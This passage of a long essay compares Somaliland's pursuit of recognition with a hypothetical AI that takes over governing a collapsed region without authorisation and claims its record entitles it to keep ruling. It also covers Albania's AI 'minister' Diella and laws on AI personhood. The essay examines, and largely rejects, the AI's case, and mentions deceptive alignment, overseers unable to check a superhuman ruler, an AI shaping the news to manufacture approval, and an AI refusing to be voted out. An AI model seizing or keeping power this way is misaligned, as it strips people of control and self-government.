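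Israel and Somaliland have since exchanged ambassadors, according to *Anticipation Deficit* (Idaan, 2026). Israel has begun training Somaliland's water engineers, and Somaliland Chronicle's *Recognition Abroad, Reckoning at Home* (2026) cites a *Telegraph* report that fifty Somaliland special forces soldiers trained in Tel Aviv. Other governments have not followed. Garowe Online's *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia's Sovereignty, Including Somaliland* (2026) reported on 25 November that the United States still regards the territory as part of Somalia.

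### Location or record?

Somaliland lies on the Gulf of Aden, opposite Yemen and close to the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait that ships must pass through to reach the Red Sea and the Suez Canal. From late 2023 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, fired missiles and drones at Israel and attacked ships in those waters. Abdullahi said in June 2026 that he had not discussed a military base with Israel but would not rule one out.

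The timing suggests that Israel recognised Somaliland for its location rather than its elections. Had elections been the reason, recognition would more likely have come in 2010, when a sitting president lost and left office and the government still controlled most of the territory, at least nominally. By 2025 Somaliland had postponed several more elections and lost control of the east, but the Houthi attacks had made its coastline much more valuable to Israel.

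Ethiopia was one of the two governments that came closest to recognising Somaliland after three decades, and both had a use for its coast. Ethiopia is landlocked, and in January 2024 it signed a memorandum with Somaliland, whose government said that Ethiopia would grant recognition in return for a lease on a stretch of shore. Ethiopia promised less in public, and shelved the plan that December after Turkey mediated between it and Somalia.

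The governments that received Abdullahi's letter, including dozens that say they want to promote democracy in Africa, could all look at the same record, and apparently only one answered. The others may have admired Somaliland's elections but given more weight to avoiding a quarrel with Somalia, Egypt and the African Union, so their silence does not prove that the record failed to impress them.

The debate in Washington is similar. An article from the University of Tartu cites the analyst Joshua Meservey, who says that recognising Somaliland has become almost a standard recommendation among American conservatives. Middle East Forum's *Recognizing Somaliland Won't Cause War; It Will Prevent One* lists the objections of the officials who have delayed recognition. They fear losing Somalia's help against terrorism, encouraging other Africans to redraw borders, and starting a war between Somaliland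 and Somalia. None of these objections concerns how Somaliland governs itself, so governing better would not answer them. In *Why the US and Its Allies Should Follow Israel's Lead*, Fried concedes that some of the risks are real but expects them to shrink if a few important states recognise Somaliland one after another.

Somaliland's supporters have noticed that strategic arguments get attention. JNS's *Is Somaliland America's next Kosovo?* bases its case on the Houthis, China's presence in Djibouti and the security of shipping. *Somaliland* (Saxafi Media, 2026) reports that Bashir Goth, the territory's representative to the United States, likewise argued at a Washington think-tank discussion that governments could no longer overlook its strategic importance in the region.

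Location cannot be the whole explanation, though. A government that wants a partner on the Gulf of Aden needs one that controls its ports, keeps its agreements and survives a change of president. Somaliland can offer this because of how it has governed itself since 1991. Good government made it useful to Israel, but usefulness does not establish a right to recognition.

### Democratising for recognition in the Caucasus

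Other de facto states also hoped that good conduct would win them recognition, some of them because of Kosovo. Caspersen (2008), in *From Kosovo to Karabakh*, studied Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which had broken away from Georgia, and Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region that had broken away from Azerbaijan. Their leaders had justified independence by national identity and past persecution. The "standards before status" policy for Kosovo suggested that outside powers might instead reward effective, democratic institutions. The leaders began to stress their elections and state-building, and these arguments gradually overtook the older ones.

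Caspersen found real changes behind the new language, mainly in Abkhazia and Karabakh. In 2004 an opposition candidate won Abkhazia's presidency even though Russia, the territory's protector, backed the government's candidate. The same year an opposition candidate became mayor of Karabakh's capital, Stepanakert. An adviser to Karabakh's president, David Babayan, told her in 2006 that "recognition will not be possible without democracy". She thought both territories had arguably built better institutions than Kosovo, with far less foreign help.

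Caspersen's evidence is stronger on what leaders believed than on what caused the reforms. Karabakh had held regular elections since 1995, and Somaliland adopted its constitution in 2001, before the UN announced its policy in Kosovo. Caspersen attributes the reforms partly to pressure from inside these societies. Democracy in Abkhazia and Karabakh was also severely limited, because most of Abkhazia's Georgians and all of Karabakh's Azerbaijanis had fled or been driven out in the wars of the early 1990s and could not vote.

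She warned that the reforms might not last. Western governments had recognised Kosovo before it met the standards, which she called a change to "status then standards". The leaders of the de facto states might conclude from this that powerful friends mattered more than democracy, and go back to authoritarian rule by one ethnic group.

Later events gave them good reason to draw that conclusion. Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia together in August 2008, after its war with Georgia, although South Ossetia had reformed much less than Abkhazia. Karabakh had held elections, but no state recognised it, not even Armenia, and the elections did not protect it when Azerbaijan retook the last of it by force in September 2023. Almost the entire population, more than 100,000 people, fled within days.

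### What the statistics show

Because a few cases can mislead, political scientists have also looked for patterns across many secessionist movements. In *Friends in High Places*, Coggins (2011) collected data on these movements and the great powers' decisions about recognising them from 1931 to 2000. Earlier models had explained how states emerge by looking at conditions inside the territory. Coggins tested whether including the great powers' interests improved the explanation. She used duration models, which estimate how much each factor raises or lowers the chance of an event over time, and found that external politics had important effects that earlier work had underrated.

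Her later summary, *How Do States Respond to Secession?* (2017), sets out the main factors.

| Factor | Effect on recognition |
|---|---|
| The territory was already an organised unit, such as a province | More likely |
| The territory crosses the borders of several countries | Less likely |
| The territory follows the borders of a former colony | More likely in the past, but Coggins does not expect this to continue |
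| A new state would weaken a government's enemies or help its friends | More likely |
| A government faces separatists at home | Less likely |
| A strong state fears that its peers will oppose recognition | Less likely |

Coggins concludes that international politics usually matters more to recognition than the territory's own features, and better explains its timing. When the strongest states agree, the rest follow. Events inside the country settle the outcome only when those states disagree. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council recognises Somaliland, so on this account it is unsurprising that Israel's decision did not lead many other states to do the same.

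She also reports that about two-thirds of those who demanded independence between 1931 and 2002 eventually got it. Somaliland's case is harder than most of these successes because Somalia has not consented to its independence. In a 2015 review on the website of the USC US-China Institute, the political scientist Ryan Griffiths points out that the parent state had consented in most of the successful cases, and that governments rarely withhold recognition once it has. Caspersen gives a much lower figure, but for self-determination conflicts, only five of which ended in independence between 1965 and 2008.

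Newer research still focuses on the great powers. *Unilateral secession, international recognition, and great power contestation* (Siroky, Popovic and Mirilovic, 2021) examines secessions that the great powers dispute. In *Power and Recognition*, Riegl, Doboš and colleagues propose a "(super)power rule" based on preliminary conclusions from their own dataset. Visoka's work on the withdrawal of recognition also supports this focus. *The Diplomacy of State Derecognition* compares Kosovo and Western Sahara with Taiwan, which has lost more than half its remaining diplomatic partners since it became a democracy in the 1990s.

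Coggins's results show that interests have shaped recognition, but they do not rule out that a good record also matters. Her sample ends before the UN adopted "standards before status", so it cannot show whether that policy changed how governments behave. Few territories have combined long self-government, competitive elections and a parent state that refuses consent, so there is little to compare Somaliland with. Coggins also notes that when the United States supports a democratic movement against a hostile dictatorship, it is hard to tell whether principle or interest decided the matter.

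### A necessary argument?

McPherson-Smith and Frazer, a former US assistant secretary of state for African affairs, make the most careful case that a record like Somaliland's should count. In an essay written around 2023 for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, they derive four conditions from the statements that President George W. Bush and his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, made when they recognised Kosovo:

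- recognition would advance American interests
- the territory's government is in actual control
- peaceful reunion with the parent state is very unlikely
- the territory has shown that democracy can work there

Deriving the four conditions from Rice's statement takes some effort. Rice mentioned Yugoslavia's break-up, ethnic cleansing and the long UN administration, and said Kosovo was not a precedent for any other situation "in the world today". McPherson-Smith and Frazer read "today" as leaving room for later cases. They turn the UN administration into a condition about democracy because, they argue, it produced Kosovo's institutions. Rice was plainly trying to rule out comparisons. But a government can't stop others from applying its reasons elsewhere, and the four conditions are a fair account of what an American president might want to know.

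They argue that Somaliland meets all four. It sits beside a vital strait and has exchanged representatives with Taiwan since 2020 despite Chinese pressure. The memory of 1988 makes reunion unthinkable to most Isaaq, and Somaliland has kept holding elections. They compare Las Anod to northern Kosovo, where Serbs also rejected a new government's authority. The comparison was reasonable when they wrote, and it still shows that Washington did not require Kosovo to control all its territory. But northern Kosovo is about a tenth of the country, and Somaliland has since lost around a third of the land it claims.

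The essay does not treat democracy as sufficient for recognition. It lists American interests first, and McPherson-Smith and Frazer stress that a president may recognise whom he likes without the approval of Congress or other countries. On this view, a territory needs a good record before American interests can work in its favour. Coggins offers some support for this. She thinks arguments about justice and human rights matter because the leaders of powerful countries believe they should. Those leaders also have to defend their decisions, and most could defend recognising an elected government more easily than recognising a warlord.

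This is too strong as a general rule. Russia recognised South Ossetia, and Turkey recognises Northern Cyprus, for reasons that had little to do with how well they were governed. A good record is closer to a requirement when a territory seeks recognition from democracies and has no foreign patron with troops there. Somaliland is in that position, so its leaders have a practical reason to hold elections on time, even if elections alone will never persuade anyone to recognise it.

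Some sympathisers want to make the link explicit. In *International recognition for Somaliland*, Opalo thinks its people deserve recognition, but that granting it fully and at once could harm their political and economic development. He would tie recognition to concrete reforms. This is the old Kosovo policy with a friendlier purpose. It would need a government willing to promise recognition if Somaliland complies, which the Kosovo policy lacked at first. The United States is the most likely to make that promise, but it has not done so.

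## Could good results give an AI legitimate authority?

Somaliland's government can at least say that its people elected it. An AI that governed without being elected or authorised by law could defend its rule only by its results. Philosophers disagree about whether results can give any ruler the right to rule. Most of the objections to judging legitimacy by results apply to the AI, though several also apply to human governments that other states recognise without hesitation.

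In a hypothetical case, a region's government collapses, and an AI system that ran the electricity grid begins to ration fuel and medicine. Later it pays teachers, settles land disputes and directs the police. No law authorises any of this. Ten years later, fewer children die, the courts work faster and minorities travel safely. The AI, or people speaking for it, argue that this record entitles it to keep governing.

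If a parliament hires an AI to collect taxes, the AI's authority comes from parliament, and a good record is a reason to renew the arrangement. In the imagined region, nobody delegated authority to the AI, so its claim to authority has to rest entirely on its record.

The AI must also hold the power itself. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, suggests that a system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could act otherwise, and is not effectively controlled by any other agent. If a company controls the system, the company is the ruler, and any claim to authority based on the system's record belongs to the company. A system could meet these conditions without being conscious, a moral agent, or a legal person.

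### The case for the claim

The best argument for the AI starts from how human governments got their power. Many states began in conquest, and few people ever agreed to live under the one that governs them. If a dynasty that seized a country can become its rightful government by ruling decently for long enough, it seems arbitrary to deny the same to an AI that took power from nobody. Replacing the AI would also mean more child deaths in the region, which anyone who wants to remove it would have to justify to parents there.

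An AI that claimed authority because it governed well would be claiming performance legitimacy, a right to rule based on good results rather than consent, election or law. Political scientists mostly apply the term to authoritarian governments that point to growth and order, and they usually mean public belief in the right to rule. Samuel Huntington argued in 1991 that such governments lose support when they perform badly, but that success also weakens their support by removing the problems that made people tolerate them.

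The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a more exact argument, the service conception of authority. It holds that an authority exists to help people do what they already have reason to do, and that its directives should reflect those reasons. Raz's main test is whether people would follow their own reasons better by treating the directives as binding than by deciding for themselves. A directive that passes replaces a person's own weighing of the matter rather than adding one more thing to weigh.

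In the imagined region, each household has reason to leave enough fuel for the hospitals, but no household knows how much that is. If the AI does know, and people who keep to their ration leave the hospitals better supplied than people who guess, then on Raz's account the ration binds them, whether or not they voted for it. The AI also has actual power, which Raz thought political authority normally requires because a body that people ignore cannot coordinate them.

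But Raz's test gives authority only over some people and on some matters. A pharmacist who knows more than the AI about a particular drug need not defer to it on that drug. Raz also limited authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself, which would exclude religion and marriage. He thought real governments claim much more authority than they have, and an AI that claimed all the powers of a state would make the same mistake.

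Allen Buchanan, the philosopher of secession, holds that states should make recognition depend on minimal standards of justice. In his account, a body may rightfully wield political power if it does a credible job of protecting basic human rights, respects those rights while doing so, and did not usurp a legitimate government. The AI in the collapsed region could meet all three conditions, but an AI that pushed aside a working government would fail the last one, however well it ruled afterwards.

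Buchanan adds a requirement that is harder for the AI to meet. A government needs democratic authorisation if its society has the institutions to provide it, because people who are moral equals should have an equal say over who wields power. Nobody in the region could have organised an election in the first year, but by the tenth, the AI's success in establishing working courts and safe roads would have made one possible, and the AI would no longer have that excuse for ruling without a vote.

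### Consent, expertise and the kind master

The American philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes between a state's justification and its legitimacy, which the argument from results conflates. To justify a state is to show that people are better off having it. Legitimacy, in his sense, is a particular state's right to impose duties on particular people, and it depends on their dealings with that state, above all on their consent. Similarly, a restaurant's quality does not entitle it to bill people who never ordered. The AI's record shows that the region is better off with it, but not that any given resident has a duty to obey it.

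Simmons accepts that on this view almost no existing state is legitimate, because almost none has its people's actual consent. If his objection counts against the AI, it also counts against France. The AI could try to meet it by asking residents to sign up, although it is hard to supply police and courts only to those who agree.

David Estlund, another American philosopher, calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that whoever knows best should be in charge. A doctor may know what a patient should eat and still have no right to make the patient eat it. Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that people can reasonably dispute anyone's claim to be the expert who should rule.

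Human technocrats face this objection too. An AI's record might end reasonable doubt about its skill, as no human expert's has, but people would still disagree about what it should use that skill for. Crime figures can't settle whether halving crime was worth a camera on every street. Raz's test partly answers the objection because it covers only questions where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. That would leave the AI in charge of fuel and vaccines but remove it from much of politics.

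The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere and nobody could stop him. By this standard the AI dominates the region even if it never makes a bad decision. A benevolent king would too, but a king is easier to restrain because he needs soldiers and clerks who may refuse his orders, and his rule ends when he dies. An AI might need nobody's cooperation and might rule indefinitely. If residents could reliably overrule it or switch it off, Pettit's objection would be much weaker, but then the AI would be governing with their permission, which is close to delegation.

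In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls described almost exactly this kind of government, but with a human in charge. What he called a "benevolent absolutism" respects human rights but gives its people no meaningful part in political decisions. Rawls denied that such a society is well-ordered, so it could not be a full member of his society of peoples. It would still have the right to defend itself against attack. That right belongs to the society, so it would protect the region's residents from an invasion but not the AI from the residents.

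Rawls thought a hierarchical society could count as decent without elections if it consulted its people through representative groups and its officials answered their objections in good faith. An AI could probably run such consultations and reply to every objection, but it would be difficult to show that the replies were sincere.

### Ends, procedures and people

Lazar explains why a good record is not enough to make authority legitimate. Power over others raises objections from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, whatever its purpose. Good ends may outweigh these objections but cannot fully resolve them. Resolving them also requires that the right people hold the power and that they follow proper procedures, such as being consistent, giving understandable reasons and allowing people to contest decisions. Lazar calls the standards for ends, procedures and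 power-holders the "what", "how" and "who" standards.

A smaller case like that of the imagined region arose during the Covid-19 pandemic. Contact-tracing apps could work properly on most phones only by using a protocol that Apple and Google had developed. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that the health authorities of democratic countries should have made that decision.

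This objection doesn't rule out all use of machines in government. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, argues that people can properly govern through algorithms if they have proper ends (the "what"), procedures (the "how") and authority (the "who"). The imagined AI could meet the "what" standard and, with published rules and a system of appeals, much of the "how". It would fail the "who" standard, because the more an institution shapes people's lives, the more its authority should come from them.

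The record can still outweigh that failure for a time. While the hospitals need electricity and no government exists to supply it, keeping the AI running is probably right. But a passenger who takes the wheel when a bus driver faints does not earn the driver's job by driving well, and the AI's permission to operate likewise ends with the emergency.

### Six tests for a superhuman governor

Most theories of authority assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines what happens when they do not. Rost's framework has six dimensions, drawn from political theory, the study of institutions and AI safety research. Rost applies each dimension first to a human institution or an existing algorithm, then to an AI far more capable than any person or organisation.

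| Dimension | What a proposal must show | Existing example | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A ground for authority beyond superior ability | A proprietary risk-scoring program in American criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, a duty to answer, and sanctions | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might remove |
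| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators with six-month terms | Failure that technical progress might remove, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | People can contest and constrain it | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' power to challenge draft EU laws | Structural failure that better institutions might mend |
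| Resilience | The wider system survives if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better institutions might mend |

The AI in this test has a much stronger claim than the one in the imagined region. It holds a defined role under a constitution, human institutions can override or dissolve it, and its mandate must be renewed periodically. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. An AI without a mandate would do worse, since nobody would have set limits for it to respect or named a body entitled to dismiss it.

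The subsidiarity failure is that the AI's role would keep growing. Legislatures would give it more work because it had done earlier work well, a crisis would push it past its limits, and the boundaries between policy areas are vague. Rost thinks written limits enforced by independent reviewers might contain this growth. The resilience failure comes from relying on a single system, and having several AI systems check one another might fix it. Both remedies are familiar from human government.

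Legitimacy and non-domination have no such remedy. On the view Rost takes from Rawls, political power must be justified by reasons that citizens can assess. Current AI is opaque, but better tools might reveal how it reaches its decisions. A far more capable system might reason in ways people could not follow even with full access. Rost treats only this second problem as structural, and concedes that if it turned out to be mere opacity, the legitimacy failure would become technical.

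The framework also shows how safeguards can fail together. A central bank's safeguards are fairly independent of each other, so a bank that explains itself badly still has to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. With a vastly more capable AI, all of these safeguards depend on the overseers being able to evaluate what it does, and they all fail if the overseers can't.

This result is partly true by definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough to sustain the usual checks, so the checks must fail once the gap is radical. Rost answers a different charge of circularity, that the AI was bound to fail the paper's democratic standards, by noting that human institutions get mixed results on the same standards. How large the gap would have to be before overseers could no longer sustain the checks is an open empirical question.

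Rost considers a proposal inadequate if it fails even one of the six dimensions, but admits that existing institutions do not satisfy all six perfectly. UNMIK, an unelected administrator with legal immunity, would have failed several.

### Can people judge a ruler far more capable than they are?

Rost considers the argument from results the strongest case for AI government. Both that argument and Raz's test require someone to check the results, and Rost doubts that people could. The AI would change conditions so much that nobody could say how people would have fared without it. It could foresee which figures people would judge it by and influence those figures. It might also be the only one able to tell whether the figures still measured what people cared about.

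Some of this is persuasive, but people can notice the results of a ruler's decisions without being able to follow how the ruler reached them. A poor chess player who cannot explain a grandmaster's moves can still see who won. Residents of the region know whether they have eaten, whether the clinic had insulin and whether the police took their neighbour away. It would be hard to fake those facts for a whole population. Few voters could explain monetary policy, but they judge human governments on much the same evidence.

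No country can rerun the last ten years under a different government, so people already judge governments by comparing the country with its neighbours or with its own past. They could judge an AI the same way if it governed one region among several. If it governed everywhere, they could compare its results only with what they remembered from before.

People would be much worse at judging harms that arrive late or out of sight. An AI might keep food cheap by draining an aquifer. It might also run everything so well that, after thirty years, nobody in the region knew how to manage a water supply. Human governments do the first kind of damage too, but outside experts can often detect it. A far more capable AI would understand the harm long before anyone else did, and if it also ran the statistics office and the news, residents would see only what it chose to publish.

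Independent statistics and foreign inspectors would help. So would audits by other AI systems, provided those systems did not share the ruler's faults. Shared faults would be a real risk if the same company had trained them all in the same way.

A good record is also weaker evidence of how an AI will govern than of how it has governed. Rost cites research on deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during evaluation but pursues different ones once in use. The League faced the same problem with Iraq's promises in 1932. Residents could fairly conclude that the AI had governed well in everything they could see and still refuse to give it powers they could never take back. Rost similarly suggests that any such AI should work only in areas where people can assess the outcomes.

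### What public acceptance would prove

If the region's residents came to accept the AI, that would be evidence that they believed it had the right to rule. But they could be mistaken, as people have been when they adored tyrants or rejected fair judges.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (July 2026), the law professor Abiri argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a political crisis, because people care about who made the rules, whether they can understand the reasons and whether they can appeal. Abiri derives three principles from this: institutions that a community already accepts should set the AI's rules, officials should explain those rules in familiar forms, and anyone affected should be able to get an impartial review.

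The main evidence comes from social media. Platforms gave far more people a way to speak and organise, yet the public still asked why a few companies should control what everyone sees. Meta created its Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about content. In Abiri's view, such bodies can improve how a company uses its power, but they don't justify the company having that power.

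The backlash against platforms cannot show how people would treat a service that worked well, because the platforms had serious faults and many people were angry about what they did. Lazar notes that ranking posts by engagement helped to spread radicalising misinformation.

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) makes an earlier and more direct proposal, that citizens help write the principles developers must use to train advanced AI in their country. Anthropic, a private company, drafted the written constitution on which it already trains its models. Public drafting would link an AI's rules to a political community. The imagined AI lacks that link, and having it would bring its claim to authority closer to delegation.

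Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which Abiri cites, supports the emphasis on reasons and appeals. Tyler's work shows that people are more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them, when the authority explains it clearly and treats them neutrally and respectfully. An AI could explain its decisions and hear objections, but people might not respond to its explanations as they would to a judge's. Even those who accepted each decision might still ask who had put the AI in charge.

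Approval of the imagined AI would also be hard to interpret, because an AI that supplied the region's news could help produce the approval it offered as evidence. Lazar counts shaping people's beliefs and desires among the main ways of exercising power, and cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted users' views.

### Diella, a minister by appointment

In September 2025, Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence, after a presidential decree allowed the prime minister, Edi Rama, to create a virtual minister. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The Standard's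 *Diella* (2025) reports that Diella's portfolio was public tenders and that Rama promised to end rampant corruption in government contracts.

Diella therefore owed its title to a government appointment rather than its record. Eight months of helping people with official documents could not show that it would judge tenders honestly. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that when Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition deputies banged on their desks and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

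By Lazar's conditions, Diella probably holds no power of its own, since the government decides what it does and a state agency, AKSHI, runs it. Whether it can be trusted therefore depends on whether those officials are honest. VoxNews' *How "Diella" was used by Kremlin propaganda to spread disinformation* reports that prosecutors made public their findings about rigged tenders at AKSHI on 16 December 2025, and that the agency's director and deputy director were placed under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of steering contracts to a criminal group for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They charged both directors, but IntelliNews reported in August 2026 that they had not yet indicted anyone.

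The suspect tenders do not include Diella's own development, and nobody has shown that the system was used corruptly. But officials who could rig a tender might also be able to alter the software that assesses it, or control which tenders the software receives. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but as of August it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. The actor Anila Bisha is also suing the government, saying it used her face and voice for Diella without permission, which the government denies. The investigation into AKSHI was still open when Diella completed its first year, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

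Rama has since described a more modest job for Diella. He told the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026 that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). In early November he told parents and grandparents that they could now talk to Diella, which would guide them from finding a service to filling in the form. Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi* (2026) reports his claim that 19 services had become easier to use. In Gazeta Telegraf's *Rama*, he also calls Diella a servant that takes on part of the administration's work, a description that fits what it visibly does better than "minister".

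Diella may still get the larger role. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026) reports that Diella introduced the government's new system of centralised procurement on 17 November. Rama said that Diella would oversee the process, according to 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). VloraNews' *Rama zgjeron “ekipin” virtual* reports that he also announced a second avatar, Gjoni, to work on procurement.

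To build a record, Diella would need results that outsiders could check, such as how many tenders it assessed, how often officials overruled it and whether more firms began to bid. If those results were good, Albania's elected government would have a reason to keep the post or extend it.

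## Why states might still refuse to recognise an AI

Albania could give Diella a title without asking any other country, because foreign governments went on dealing with Albania. The AI in the imagined region would have to persuade other states to accept it as the region's government before it could borrow abroad, sign treaties or claim immunity in foreign courts. Those states could refuse even if they believed every figure in its ten-year record.

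### A ruler without a people

The AI could become the government of a state, but not a state itself. A state needs a permanent population, and the residents would be the region's population whoever governed them. If the residents form a people with a right of self-determination, they could use that right to keep or dismiss the AI, but the AI could not use it against them.

An AI has no people of its own. No treaty or court has accepted that a million copies of a system are a people, and doing so would make voting meaningless, since whoever owned the most computers could quickly create a majority. Some bodies have rights in international law without a population. The Sovereign Order of Malta, a Catholic order that lost its island in 1798, still exchanges ambassadors with more than a hundred states, but it does not claim to rule a territory. The UN did rule Kosovo, but under a mandate from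 the Security Council, which the AI does not have.

States might also refuse recognition because of how the AI came to power. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, states must not recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that no state may set aside, such as the ban on aggression. That duty would apply if a foreign government used the AI to seize the region. It is less clear whether it would apply if the AI seized power from a state by itself, because these rules bind states and the AI is not one.

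Southern Rhodesia is probably the closest precedent. Its white minority government declared independence from Britain in November 1965. It controlled the territory and had a working administration, but the Security Council told all states not to recognise it, and none ever did. The objection was that a small minority ruled without the majority's consent, which better administration could not have changed. An AI that refused to let residents vote it out would face the same objection.

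The AI in the collapsed region did not overthrow anyone, which helps its case. But a state still exists after its government collapses. Somalia kept its UN seat even though it had no effective central government for most of the 1990s. If the region belongs to a state like that, other governments could regard the AI as holding another state's territory.

States that refused to recognise an AI could still accept some of its official acts. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa's rule over Namibia was illegal, but that states should still accept registrations of births, deaths and marriages there, because the inhabitants would suffer otherwise. Governments could accept school certificates from the AI-governed region on the same basis.

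### Legal personality

To own a treasury or appear in court in its own name, the AI would also need legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that every legal system that has ruled on the matter treats AI as an object. The paper distinguishes fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates and can dissolve, from natural persons, meaning human beings, who exist anyway and whom the law only recognises. Under the constitutive theory of state recognition, other states create a new state by recognising it, much as the law creates a company, whereas under the declaratory theory the state already exists, as a newborn child does.

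In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), Simon Chesterman, the legal scholar who criticised UNMIK's lack of accountability in 2001, considers two reasons for making an AI a legal person. One is convenience. If nobody can say whether the programmer or the owner caused an accident, a court could hold the machine liable. Chesterman objects that this would let the humans escape liability. The maker of a driverless car could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Companies are different because people run them, and a court can usually trace a decision back to someone.

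The other reason is moral worth, and Chesterman finds no evidence yet that any AI system is conscious. He concludes that most legal systems could give AI personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He does not rule it out for the future, and writes that a shared vocabulary of rights and duties with machines "must be earned, not presumed". The wording resembles earned sovereignty, but a system would have to show sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. Ten years of running clinics well would, at most, be evidence of accountability.

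### Limited persons and outright bans

Legal personality, like sovereignty in Hooper and Williams's account, has parts that legislators can grant separately. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes that an AI should run an operating company with a fixed purpose, inside a holding company that humans control. The operating company could own assets, make contracts and answer in court. Its legal powers would be conditional and revocable, and could expand as trust grew. Brensing separates legal agency from moral status, so nobody would first have to decide whether the system was conscious. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union is in preparation.

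Other proposals avoid personhood. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) would register each AI agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or organisation, with authority that can be revoked. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems already hold power in their own right and should face checks and balances like those on governments and companies, without granting them personhood.

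Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies, may go further than any of these. According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), a draft bill there would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, a legal entity through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued, under state supervision. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported in November that the draft had not reached the state's legislature.

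In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that Delaware's plan is a step onto a slippery slope, because almost any rights for AI, including companies with no humans in them, would lead towards the disempowerment of people. They want a natural person to control every system and courts to be able to read its decisions. New Zealand made a river a legal person in 2017 and no such slide followed, but unlike a river, a company run by a capable AI could lobby for more rights.

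Several American states have already acted against AI personhood. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, as well as for plants, land and the weather. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that had passed or considered similar laws by June 2026. Tennessee's became law in April, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's bill stalled, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* and a bill in Missouri would also declare AI systems nonsentient. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that a Democratic legislator in Kentucky plans a bill too.

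| State | Measure | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars AI personhood | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Bars AI personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Government bodies may neither grant nor recognise AI personhood | Law since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | "Person" in the state's code does not include AI | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | AI systems are not persons and hold no legal rights | Passed the House 94 to 2, then stalled in the Senate |
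| Ohio | AI is nonsentient and may not obtain personhood | Pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability | Planned in September 2026 |

Legislators mostly worry that companies will blame their software for the harm it does. But Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) also mentions attempts in Wyoming and abroad to enter AI systems as candidates for public office, so the sponsors were at least aware of the idea of an AI ruler. Only the president can recognise a foreign government, whatever state laws say, but these laws suggest that a president who recognised an AI would have few defenders in either party.

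### Would one sponsor be enough?

A supporter of the AI could reply that it needs only one willing country. Chesterman himself thinks that if one state gave an AI legal personality, others would probably accept it. This is plausible in commercial law, where courts routinely let foreign companies sue without asking whether they could have been formed under local law. If Delaware passes its bill, an AI-managed company might be able to trade even in Utah, because Utah bans personhood for the AI and the legal person would be the company.

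Even this step has met resistance. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for documents about the plan. One of Chesterman's options for the future is an international charter to stop any country from acting alone to grant or deny AI recognition in a way that disrupts other countries' laws.

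The reply is much weaker for an AI that seeks to rule. A government gives up little by accepting a foreign company, but accepting a foreign ruler means giving up legal rights against it. A sponsor also can't hand over authority it doesn't have. It could make the AI a company, a minister or even a citizen, as Saudi Arabia did with a robot called Sophia in 2017, but none of these would give the AI the right to govern a region outside the sponsor's borders.

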